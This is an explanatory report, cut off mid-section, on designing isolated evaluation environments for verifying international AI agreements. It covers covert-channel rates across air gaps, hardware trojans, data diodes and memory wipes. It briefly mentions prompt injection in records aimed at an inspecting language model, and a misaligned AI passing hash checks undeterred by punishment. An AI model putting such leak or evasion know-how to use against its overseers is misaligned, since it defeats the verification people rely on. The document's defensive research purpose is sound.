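# How air gaps, redundancy and minimal disclosure protect evaluation environments in AI compute verification

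## What an evaluation environment does and why it is hard to secure

AI compute verification is the study of how one party can show another that it uses its AI hardware as promised. Most of this research is about agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China, on how they develop and deploy advanced AI. A state may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot check that others do the same, because one-sided restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). A typical rule would allow a powerful model to be widely deployed only after its risks to international security have been evaluated.

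The records that would prove compliance are also among the most valuable secrets a state or company holds. They include model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), code, training data and customers' conversations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. One proposed way around it is an evaluation environment, a small set of isolated, programmable computers that examine the confidential records and release only a verdict.

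So far, such an environment exists only as a design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes one as part of a larger system. Naci Cankaya works in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the text as a working paper on 23 June 2026. He presents it as a draft of his current best idea, invites specialists to correct it, and describes his account of the threats as under-developed. At his request, an explainer that he reviewed, *If you can't trust then verify*, notes that many pieces still need extensive work.

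### The parties, the rules and the threat

The prover is the party that operates the monitored AI hardware and must show that it follows the rules. The verifier checks the prover's claims. Harack and colleagues note that under a mutual agreement each state takes both roles, so the United States would be the prover for American data centres and the verifier for Chinese ones. In Cankaya's worst-case assumption, each party is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world. The prover is assumed to want to break the rules in secret, and the verifier to want to use the inspection to steal weights, code and data.

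Cankaya's example rules include a duty to keep a model's written reasoning readable, a duty to report AI systems during and after training, a ban on deploying any model that is not on an approved list (even inside the company that made it), and a list of forbidden uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Coarse measurements, such as the total computation used in a training run, are not enough to check compliance with these rules, because they do not show whether the model now serving customers is approved or what the customers are doing with it. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each run of an input through a model. He considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, since it can be detected only from the content of the exchange. He reasons that a system that can catch this can also catch unapproved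 models and secret training.

That reasoning holds only for hardware the verifier knows about. A reader of the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that a state could build data centres in secret. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important, but left it out of scope. Baker and colleagues likewise treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate goal with its own methods.

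Perfect security against opponents of this calibre is out of reach, and Cankaya does not ask for it. He relies on a notion from cryptography, the covert adversary: a party that will cheat in any way it can, provided it expects to escape detection. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, devised it for joint computations among parties who distrust one another, and they name politics and diplomacy among the settings it fits. Their definition contains a number ε, the deterrence factor, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If an adversary follows a strategy that can succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε·p. Cankaya turns the idea into a rule of thumb, under which cheating does not pay when

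probability of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain.

A state that would gain 10 from a secret workload and lose 200 if exposed should be deterred once the chance of detection passes 5 percent. This favours the defender, who can combine several imperfect detectors, all of which the state must evade on every attempt. But Cankaya acknowledges that the state can build a replica of the verification equipment, rehearse attacks on it in private and use only the ones that work reliably.

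Deterrence also protects the verifier better than the prover. Aumann and Lindell stress that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. In the weaker of their formulations, a cheat may learn the other side's private data even when it is caught. Only their strictest formulation requires that a detected cheat learn nothing. A prover caught running a forbidden workload can face consequences that undo much of the benefit, but a verifier caught after copying model weights still has the weights. A good chance of detection is therefore a much poorer substitute for prevention when the prover's secrets are at stake.

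False alarms are a further weakness. When a record fails a check, the failure alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a bug in the evaluation software. One reader of the forum version argued that a cheater could let some checks fail, stay within the normal rate of false alarms and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing them. In the paper, Cankaya proposes testing the system until its typical errors are known, and having both parties agree beforehand on a procedure of escalating investigation that ends by attributing the anomaly to malice or malfunction. He has not specified that procedure, and asks readers what it should look like. Another reader observed that the threat model contains only human coalitions. A misaligned AI model working through permitted channels would produce traffic that passes the hash checks, and it might not be deterred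 by the prospect of later punishment.

### Why evidence capture is separate from evaluation

Network taps, devices on the cables that carry data into and out of a group of AI servers, collect evidence continuously. The evaluation environment later examines a small random sample of that evidence.

The taps send the verifier only hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find different data that produces the same string. The verifier therefore cannot read a record from its hash, but can later check whether a record the prover produces is the original. A hash used this way is called a commitment. In a challenge, the verifier chooses commitments and demands that the records behind them go into the evaluation environment. To answer, the prover has to keep the records, or the means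 of reproducing them exactly, for as long as the agreement requires.

A device with such a narrow task can be very simple. Cankaya suggests fixed circuits that parse the addressing and transport information on each network packet and never interpret the content. Such a device runs no software, so there is very little to attack, and the prover can predict its output exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) works out such a tap in detail. An optical splitter, a passive glass component that copies the light in a fibre, gives the prover the same stream of hashes that goes to the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that nothing else went out. The paper does not cover the next two steps, repeating the computations and judging whether they complied with the rules. It assigns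 them to a separate secure cluster, which therefore contains most of the complexity.

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. The tap's TCB is a few fixed circuits. The evaluation environment must reassemble files from a byte stream that the tap has cut at arbitrary points, rerun large AI models, and run screening programs on the results. These tasks require processors, drivers, numerical libraries and much other code, and a flaw or planted backdoor in any part of the TCB could defeat the claim. Cankaya accepts that the environment will "inevitably require larger TCBs with more attack surface".

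He chooses not to shrink it by fixing the tests in hardware, as he does for the taps, because the rules of an agreement will change and he wants new rules to require only new software. Some rules also can't be reduced to a simple formula. An exact comparison is enough to check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation assists a fraud takes judgement, and the environment may need a language model to inspect it.

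Programmability also helps with deterrence. A prover who knows the screening test can design a violation to pass it. If the verifier may re-examine old records with newer software, the prover must guess which patterns future software will detect. Cankaya adds that the date of an audit still matters, since consequences deter only if they arrive in time.

The drawback is that somebody has to load new programs into machines that hold the prover's secrets in readable form. A malicious screening program could try to hide a piece of a secret in its verdict. The records are also a danger, because they can contain text that a cheating prover wrote to mislead the inspector. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the target is a language model, and Cankaya lists resistance to it among the open problems.

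### One request, from tap to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre. The request enters the servers over a tapped cable, and the model's answer leaves over the same cable. Cankaya assumes that the prover has no other way to communicate with these servers. The tap handles one continuous stream of bytes in which the question and answer are mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic.

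The tap computes hashes over groups of packets and sends them over a split fibre to both parties, which store them. It does not add time stamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information. Instead, each party records when each hash arrives. The prover checks the hashes against its own copy of the traffic, then writes a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which files. One claim might be that a certain range covers the answer to a certain request. Nobody has to trust the manifest, because the evaluation environment can test it. The manifest lets the verifier challenge a particular type of record. Without it, the verifier could only pick a range of hashes and hope that it covered whole files.

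Weeks or months later, the verifier's random selection falls on the hashes that cover this exchange. Evaluation then runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends the challenge into the environment over a link that carries data in one direction only.
2. The prover supplies the plaintext behind the hashes, the matching manifest entries, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Inside the environment, each party has its own trusted machine. Each machine reassembles the question and answer and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.
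4. Each machine has the declared model process the question again, and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Screening software examines the exchange: whether it was ordinary use of a model or part of a training run, whether the model is on the approved list, whether the content points to a forbidden use.
6. The machines compare their verdicts.
7. If the verdicts match, the result goes to both parties over a filtered link. When nothing is wrong it may consist only of the challenged hashes, and when something is wrong it may point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

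The fourth step links the record to the hardware. A matching recomputation is evidence that the declared model produced the bytes, while a matching hash proves only that they crossed the cable. Recomputation therefore makes it much harder for the prover to run one model while declaring another.

Three outcomes stop the process early. If a challenged record is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the challenge outright, and so in effect bears the risk of lost or damaged storage. If the recomputation does not reproduce the recorded answer, an investigation has to find out whether the prover declared false technical details, the workload differed from what was claimed, or the equipment malfunctioned. If the machines reach different verdicts, no verdict leaves the environment and the disagreement triggers an investigation. Cankaya regards the conduct of these investigations as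 partly a political question and does not settle it, although much of the system's deterrent force depends on it because two of the three outcomes can have innocent causes.

### Why the design does without a shared chip

Duplicate machines would be unnecessary if both states could inspect one processor and agree to trust it. Cankaya advises the field to give this goal very low priority, mainly because someone can alter a chip's circuit before it reaches the data centre. Such an alteration is called a hardware trojan, and no later software update can remove it. Most companies that design chips send the layout to an outside foundry, which gives others an opportunity to make such a change.

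Cankaya's example comes from *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014). Dopants are the impurities that give regions of silicon their electrical properties. By changing the dopant polarity of existing transistors, Becker and colleagues altered the function of two security circuits, one of them derived from the random number generator in an Intel processor. They added no circuitry, and every wiring layer looked legitimate. Cankaya overstates the difficulty of detecting such trojans by calling it nearly impossible even with an electron microscope. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues stripped a chip built on the same principle down to its contact layer and could distinguish all the dopant combinations in electron microscope images. However, imaging that layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as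 imaging a metal layer.

More recent work supports his position better. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed electron microscope images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In all four, they found pairs of standard cells (the ready-made blocks designers use to build a chip) that perform different logical functions but look the same from the back of the chip. In most pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. By swapping such cells, they built a backdoor into a small processor core that gives an attacker privileges the chip should deny. The swap did not show up in the images, and one person with access to the design files could make it.

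Dorschel and colleagues suggest keeping the easily confused cells out of sensitive designs, and they note that more expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs. But they consider only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another, and they see no practical defence against a foundry that can make any change it likes. High-resolution inspection also usually destroys the chip, so an inspector examines a sample and has to infer that the installed chips are the same. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and co-authors, which similarly concluded that no single technique across the whole chain of design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

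Arms control offers a precedent. Inspectors have long wanted a device that measures a nuclear warhead and displays only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that thirty years of research had not produced one that satisfied both host and inspector, and attributes the failure to a lack of trust in the electronics. Rerunning a modern AI model takes vastly more complex hardware than those devices, which only had to compare radiation measurements.

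Not everyone in the field agrees. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides verify together, and Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as a research problem worth funding. Timing explains part of the difference. Cankaya wants a system that states could install on existing hardware within weeks or months, and a programme to prove chips trustworthy would take far longer. His evidence shows that a mutually trusted processor is not available now and will be hard to obtain. That is enough for his purpose, though it does not show that such a processor is impossible.

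He proposes instead that each party bring its own trusted machine. Both sides then have to accept only simple optical components, such as splitters, which contain no logic and which an inspector can check under a microscope. This is easier, but each party still needs hardware it can trust. Cankaya's own rule is that a party should distrust any processor it did not manufacture and assemble domestically, even after inspection, so each participant needs its own chip industry or has to accept a weaker standard. He also concedes that hardening a supply chain enough to satisfy even one government takes years. A system ready within months would therefore have to use trusted hardware the parties already have.

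### What each side fears

The verifier's worst case is a forged verdict of "compliant". To forge one, a cheating prover would have to take control of the verifier's own machine, which stands on the prover's premises, and make it produce plausible false results. If other parties' machines must return the same result, the prover would have to deceive or control those too. Switching off the monitoring equipment would not help, because the verifier would notice that hashes or verdicts had stopped arriving.

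The worst outcome for the prover is losing its weights and its customers' data to a foreign government. In the evaluation environment, a machine that a rival built or chose processes this material in plaintext. Cankaya identifies three ways it could leak: the official output link, a side channel (an unintended path such as radio emission, power draw or timing), and the inspectors and guards. He assumes the prover will refuse the arrangement unless it can confirm at all times exactly what enters and leaves the verifier's devices. His design therefore keeps the environment inside the prover's facility and lets no confidential data leave the site, even encrypted.

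To make up for the large TCB, Cankaya proposes three layers of protection. An air gap physically isolates the machines, so data can enter or leave only through the agreed, monitored links. With redundancy, several independently sourced machines process the same records, and a result is released only if their outputs match. Minimal disclosure limits the released result to so few possible messages that it can carry little secret information.

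## The air gap: isolating the machines that see the secrets

Cankaya recommends an evaluation environment made up of three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three sit behind the air gap inside the prover's data centre. The air gap must block every communication path in both directions, except for the agreed links, so that the verifier's cluster can't signal to anyone outside and the prover can't alter its verdict from outside.

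For the details, Cankaya relies on *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey he wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after three weeks of research. The survey addresses a different problem, isolating the prover's own AI servers. The adversary there is the prover, who owns the building and wants to smuggle data past the network taps. In the evaluation environment, the building's owner is the defender, and the main adversary is the verifier, who supplies one of the machines. This reversal changes how much leakage is acceptable and which defences are good enough.

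### How much leakage each place can tolerate

MIRI considers it tolerable for the air gap around the prover's servers to leak a few kilobits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, moving it in or out would take about three and a half years. A link that slow is also useless for the usual way of training one model across several sites, and nearly useless for secretly running a model across them. Some companies already protect their weights by limiting bandwidth. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave its servers, because weights are very large and text is small.

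Cankaya writes that even a single-digit number of bits leaking from the evaluation environment could be consequential. A leak of one bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or 10,800 characters of plain text. The full 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 17,000 years to leak at that rate, so the strict limit is meant to protect shorter secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, and a single bit is enough to reveal to the verifier whether a given record came from a military customer.

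Slow channels are still useful to an attacker. *SPECTER* (2026) presents a covert channel out of air-gapped computers and, because its rates are low, concentrates on short, valuable secrets instead of bulk data. Cankaya writes that there is practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier, but he sets no numerical limit for the environment and leaves open what allowance, if any, the parties should make for technical failures.

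### What limits a hidden channel

Every physical channel has a maximum rate, which the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives as

C = B · log₂(1 + SNR).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power at the receiver. A defender can rarely control B, since an attacker may use any frequency that gets through, but the SNR is easier to influence. If P is the power of the strongest signal an attacker can send without being noticed, a is the fraction of that power that passes the shielding, and J is the power of the noise the defender adds, then the SNR is at most P · a / J.

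MIRI calculates how weak a signal must be to limit a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second. The logarithm in the capacity formula, log2(1 + SNR), can then be at most 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one millionth. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can therefore be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, about 0.0000007. This is about −62 dB, on a scale where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. The signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

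By the same formula, capacity is almost exactly proportional to the SNR for signals this weak, so meeting the stricter target requires lowering the SNR by 10 dB for each tenfold cut in the leak. Limiting the same band to 1 bit per second requires an SNR of about −92 dB, and limiting it to one bit per day requires about −141 dB. Real transmitters fall well short of the theoretical maximum, which helps the defender, but shielding and noise can't guarantee that nothing leaks, because capacity reaches zero only when no signal arrives at all.

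### The paths through the gap

Researchers have been finding ways across air gaps for years. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier on Security, 2018) describes how Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University made offline computers leak data through fan noise, changes in air temperature and the blinking of a drive light. The group also extracted data from a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. MIRI lists the kinds of channel that physics allows in a data centre, says the list is finite and can be fully covered, and invites readers to find omissions.

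| Path | Published rate | Main defence in MIRI's design |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kbit/s at very close range; 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kbit/s over 0.7 m; 180 kbit/s over 6 m | Metal enclosure, jamming, inspection |
| Ultrasound in metal | 17 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm of steel | Air between racks, vibration isolation beneath them |
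| Power cables | 1 kbit/s with software alone; several Mbit/s with added hardware | Filters, jamming |
| Cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s for electrical signals (estimate) | Earthing the water and letting it fall through air |
| Hidden optical fibre | Mbit/s range, even if the fibre only senses vibration (estimate) | Inspection, conversion of light to electrical signals at the boundary |
| Slow magnetic fields | 40 bit/s at 1.5 m through a Faraday cage | None |

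Most of the fastest results come from purpose-built transmitters under good laboratory conditions. The steel experiment used transducers fixed with gel to clean, flat surfaces. A device hidden in a crowded rack would do worse. But this should not reassure the prover much, because the verifier builds or chooses its own machine and could design a transmitter into it.

The last row of the table matters most for the evaluation environment. MIRI deliberately leaves magnetic and thermal channels out of its defences because their low frequencies keep them far below a kilobit per second. That is reasonable for the prover's servers, but next to a machine that holds secrets, a channel carrying 40 bits per second could leak about 3.5 million bits a day.

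People can also carry data across an air gap, either on a flash drive taken in and out or on an everyday object that receives a covert signal. *SmartAttack* (2025) describes an attack in which a computer sends data to a smartwatch by ultrasound. A guard or inspector could wear such a watch past the machines without knowing what it recorded.

### Whether the defences reach the stricter target

Metal enclosures work best against radio. At the 800 megahertz used in the memory-chip experiment, MIRI calculates that one millimetre of steel is about 140 skin depths thick, and each skin depth weakens the wave by roughly 9 dB. The wall is therefore more than sufficient, and the leaks come through doors and the openings for air, water and cables. For whole data centres, MIRI suggests using cheap sheet metal, with openings that make at least two right-angle turns, and accepting the remaining leakage.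 Tests indicate that some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification do better, weakening radio signals by 100 dB between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. That standard is hard to maintain in an enclosure that needs strong airflow, heavy power cables and many fibres, but it is easier to maintain for a few racks than for a few thousand.

Jamming makes up for imperfect walls. The defender fills the enclosure with noise that the attacker cannot predict and so cannot subtract. This noise could also hide the attacker from the defender's sensors, but a military technique called look-through prevents this. In one form, the jammer pauses while a sensor listens, too briefly for the attacker to react. In the other, the jammer runs continuously, and the sensor cancels the noise using its pattern, which the defender knows. Engineers have achieved 39 dB of cancellation with ordinary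 radios.

The prover would have to operate the jammer in the evaluation environment, since the jammer protects the prover's secrets. The verifier would then have to accept a strong transmitter, controlled by its rival, next to its own machine. MIRI considers such noise harmless to electronics, but Cankaya lists fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it makes errors, among the attacks on which he wants expert advice. The two parties would at least have to agree on a maximum power and measure it together.

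Power cables are harder to protect. A filter has to let the mains current through, at about 60 hertz, and the highest-grade commercial filters typically also pass signals in the kilohertz range. With a usable band of 10 kilohertz and a signal as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second. MIRI expects jamming to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. MIRI's example has eight cables per rack, so three racks would have 24. Even at 10 bits per second each, those cables could together carry about 21 million bits a day. That is a good result for the prover's servers, but far too much leakage for the evaluation environment.

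Distance protects against slowly changing magnetic fields better than thicker walls do. In one measurement that MIRI cites, a centimetre of copper blocked fields alternating at 100 kilohertz but let those below 200 hertz through. The field of a small coil falls with the cube of the distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at 15 metres than at 1.5 metres. The prover owns the building, so it can easily keep the area around the machine clear. To leak secrets this way, a verifier's machine would need a receiver within range, and the verifier would have to get one into a facility that its rival guards.

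A small environment is also easier to inspect. If a fraction p of all racks hides a device and inspectors examine n racks at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided an examination never misses. With 1 percent of racks affected and ten examined, this is less than 10 percent. In an environment of three racks, which Cankaya thinks may be enough, inspectors can examine every one. They could still miss a transmitter built into a chip. X-ray images help when there is a trustworthy reference to compare them with, but if the verifier designed the machine, it would also supply the reference. Standard commercial parts would be easier to check. MIRI is unsure whether even destructive inspection favours the defender.

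The strongest reason to think the stricter target is within reach is that heavy protection for a few racks would add little to the cost of a large data centre. MIRI estimates that the parts for its design cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, which is at most about 0.5 percent of the racks' value at its assumed price of $4 million each. At that price, a data centre with 1,000 racks contains $4 billion of hardware. Spending $12 million to protect a three-rack environment, as much as the racks themselves cost, would add only 0.3 percent. That money could pay for guards, thick walls and wide empty zones that nobody could afford for the whole site.

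Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They consider it fairly easy to rule out wired connections but much harder to rule out every meaningful electromagnetic signal, and they find it unclear how anyone could reliably verify that a facility is air-gapped. The difficulty they see is that monitoring equipment becomes a path for leaks if it is connected to the outside, and if it isn't, the parties need some way to check that neither of them has tampered with it. Cankaya's sensors around the prover's servers send only an alarm, which reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it, since someone could trigger the alarm deliberately to send a message.

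Researchers have measured the rates these attacks achieve, but nobody has yet built the combined defence. MIRI itself says that states would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a plan for 18 months of work in which one group builds systems and another tries to break them. It cites an assessment by the engineering firm Amodo that ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. On present evidence, leaks through radio and sound look manageable for a small, well-guarded room, but leaks through power cables and slow magnetic fields need more protection than the published design offers.

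### Where to put the environment

Cankaya prefers an environment inside each monitored facility, because then no confidential data has to leave the site. But having more environments creates more chances of a leak. If each of fifty environments had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one leaked would be 39 percent. This arrangement also exposes the verifier, whose machines stand in buildings that its rival controls.

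The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would instead be under neutral control, preferably in a country aligned with neither side. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Records would arrive encrypted. If the site is air-gapped, couriers could bring the data and the decryption keys separately, with each key locked so that only the intended machine can use it. Using a neutral site also protects the verifier's secrets, since the verifier may not want the prover to learn how its tests for violations work.

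The parties can give a single site far more protection. But one leak there could expose records from every data centre that uses it, and the host state could seize the building by force. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory in the facility. They think construction could begin right away, but they say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they call the feasibility of neutral data centres a major crux for AI verification. Cankaya treats a shared site as the alternative to his own plan and notes that it would need a secure way to move data out of the prover's facilities.

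One party could also control the enclosure while the other controls the computers inside it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* includes two versions of this arrangement. Either the prover repeats the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier repeats it inside one that the prover controls.

The two versions need isolation for different reasons. When the prover's hardware does the work, the secrets stay on machines the prover trusts, and the walls mainly have to stop outside help, such as a correct answer that another computer sends in. The prover must still worry about sensors in walls it does not control. When the verifier's hardware does the work, the walls have to keep secrets in, so it makes sense for the prover to own them. Cankaya's plan resembles the second version, but the prover and a third party also run their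 own machines alongside the verifier's.

### Power, installation and repair

Cankaya lists the environment's power supply as an open question. The power cable can leak information to the outside, and whoever supplies the electricity can interfere with the machines. Harack and colleagues note that measuring an AI chip's power use a thousand times a second can reveal data from the model running on it. A prover that supplies the power could therefore try to learn about the verifier's secret tests, or vary the voltage to cause errors.

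Batteries inside the enclosure would remove the need for a power cable during an audit, at least for small workloads. Large workloads would need very big batteries. The chips alone in a rack of 72 NVIDIA B200s, at up to 1,200 watts each, use up to 86 kilowatts, so three racks could need more than 250 kilowatt-hours for every hour of work.

Cankaya also leaves open how to install the machines securely. Each party has to be sure that nobody altered its own machine on the way in, and that the other machines contain nothing hidden. Harack and colleagues propose having inspectors present at installation and whenever someone replaces or reconfigures hardware. They point out that converting an existing building may save little, because inspectors would have to check all of it.

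After installation, the enclosure has to deal with intruders. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two types of enclosure for AI chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the attempt and reacts, for example by erasing all data and keys, and it needs a battery so that cutting the power does not disable it. An environment full of plaintext would need a tamper-responsive enclosure, because punishment cannot undo a theft of secrets. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the best current products. Guards are still necessary, though, because Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat these products, at a cost they find hard to estimate.

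Cooling and repairs make it harder to keep an enclosure sealed. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so that no liquid crosses. They would also prefer never to open an enclosure once it is closed, but the more chips it contains, the sooner one will fail. Spare chips can take over from broken ones. This suits an evaluation environment, which serves no customers and can tolerate some lost speed.

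### Erasing and removing machines

A machine that has processed secrets may still hold them after an audit, and a party that distrusts the hardware can't rely on an ordinary delete command to remove them. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a tested alternative. The checker sends a random starting value, and the machine uses it to compute enough data to fill its entire memory. The checker then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that had kept something else in memory would have to recompute the missing data and could not finish in time. In Amodo's setup, a processor can perform about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in the allowed millisecond, while recomputing one missing entry takes at least 65,536. All memory in the system has to be filled and checked at once, or the machine could move secrets from one part to another.

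Amodo built a working version on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and ran speed tests on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. From these tests, it estimates that the working memory of a more recent GB200 server tray would take about 43 minutes. Disks are far slower. A drive advertised to write at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, so a tray with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than a day. An evaluation environment could avoid most of this delay by having no disks.

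The memory that the procedure leaves unerased is a bigger problem than its speed. Amodo developed the procedure to show that the prover's servers hold no undeclared work, and a small remainder is acceptable for that purpose. Drivers and the operating system have to survive the wipe, and Amodo expects the part it cannot erase to stay below one gibibyte. But a gibibyte is more than 8 billion bits, and in the evaluation environment a few bits may matter. The procedure also covers only the memory that the checker knows about. In the evaluation environment, the verifier would have to prove that its own machine has been erased, and a verifier that wanted to keep data could have hidden an extra memory chip.

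Wiping is therefore useful between audits, while the machine stays behind the air gap, but it is a weak reason to let the machine leave. It is safer for the prover if nothing with memory ever comes out intact, including broken parts that would normally go back to the manufacturer. But a verifier that suspects the prover of tampering with the machine will want to take it to its own laboratory, where it has the time and tools to examine it thoroughly. The parties would have to agree in advance whether this examination can take place inside the enclosure, and who destroys the machine afterwards.

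## The permitted links: one-way input and sanitised output

The air gap around an evaluation environment needs deliberate openings for challenges, records and verdicts. Cankaya uses optical fibre for these links because each party can copy the light in a fibre and see exactly what the other sends.

### The challenge link

A challenge is a short list of hashes and poses little risk to the prover, but the fibre that carries it could also transmit data in the other direction. The verifier's machine inside the environment reads the prover's secrets, and the verifier holds the other end of the fibre, so those secrets could leave the building through it.

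The main defence is a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Cankaya suggests using an optical isolator, which engineers normally use to keep reflected light out of lasers. An isolator works only for certain wavelengths, so he adds further barriers. The transmitter outside has no receiver, so it could not read a reply, and the machine inside has no laser, so it has no proper means of sending one. The prover also places splitters before and after the isolator and watches for light in the blocked direction. It doesn't have to decode this light, since no signal should ever travel that way.

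The splitters themselves don't enforce the direction. They generally divide light in one direction and combine it in the other, according to the Fiber Optic Association's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*. If one of the three machines behind a splitter contained a hidden laser, its light could reach the shared fibre. A separate isolator on each branch would help prevent this.

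A one-way link also rules out TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, because TCP requires the receiver to confirm what has arrived. The verifier would not know whether a challenge had arrived until the verdict came out, and it would have to send extra data to guard against transmission errors.

### Why both sides can accept glass

The simplest splitter consists of two glass fibres fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other. Another type is a glass chip with light paths etched into it. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that neither contains transistors, firmware or logic that anyone could update. An inspector therefore only has to confirm that a splitter contains nothing except glass, whereas trusting a processor requires knowing what its circuits will do in every situation. Because this check may require cutting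 the splitter open, Cankaya wants parts that staff can replace during operation, so that either party can take one to a laboratory at any time.

The devices at the ends of the fibre are harder to trust. A fast receiver needs a digital signal processor to turn changes in brightness into bits, and that chip, like any other, could hide a trojan. Each party therefore connects its own receiver to its own branch of the splitter.

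Copying a signal also weakens it. According to FOA's *Optical splitter*, a two-way splitter typically loses 3.6 dB, which leaves about 44 percent of the light on each branch. A four-way splitter, enough for three machines and the prover's monitor, loses 6.8 dB and leaves about 21 percent. This loss is a serious problem on the fastest links in a data centre, because faster links need more light. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya cites a receiver that needs about 0.1 milliwatts of signal at 56 billion symbols per second, and another that needs about 0.33 milliwatts at twice that speed. An evaluation environment has no customers waiting, so it can use slower links.

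### Records, programs and the shared transmitter

The prover's records enter by fibre too, and a splitter delivers the same bytes to all the machines, so the prover can't send one version of a record to the verifier's machine and another to its own. It can't substitute a false record either, because the machines check everything against the hashes.

However, the same check makes it impossible to clean the records on the way in, because changing a single byte would break the hash match. A record that contains an attack on the software reading it will therefore arrive intact. Data diodes control only which way data travels, so the machines that read the records have to withstand hostile content.

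Cankaya leaves open which device should transmit the shared input. The light that the splitter divides has to come from a laser, which could belong to the prover or the verifier. A prover that owned the laser could drop an awkward challenge or replace it with a harmless one. If the verifier owned it, the prover's plaintext would pass through one more machine that the prover distrusts, and that machine would also have to sit behind the air gap.

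Separate transmitters, one for the verifier's challenges and one for the prover's records, would solve part of the problem. Under Cankaya's proposal, the verdict lists the hashes that the machines examined, so the verifier would notice a substituted challenge. Before running a program, the machines can check that both parties have signed its code. It then matters less who transmits the code, although the sender could still withhold it.

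### Cleaning the verdict

The outgoing link is the most sensitive for the prover because its contents are meant to reach the verifier. After the machines compare their verdicts, the result passes through several more steps.

| Step | Who controls it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| A splitter copies the outgoing signal to the prover, who compares it with its own result | Nobody (passive glass) | Prover |
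| A gateway turns the light into electrical bits and sends them on with a new laser | Prover | Prover |
| The gateway sends the bits in batches or at random times | Prover | Prover |
| A second splitter returns a copy of the cleaned signal to the verifier's machine, which compares it with what it sent | Nobody (passive glass) | Verifier |

The first splitter is not enough, because a receiver detects only the properties of light it was built to detect. The verifier's machine could send the correct verdict as changes in brightness and hide a second message in very slight shifts of wavelength or polarisation. The prover's receiver would report only the correct verdict, while a special receiver at the verifier's end could read the second message.

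The gateway closes this channel by optical-electrical-optical (OEO) conversion. It reads the incoming light as bits, then uses its own laser to send those bits as new light, so the outgoing light carries none of the hidden modulation.

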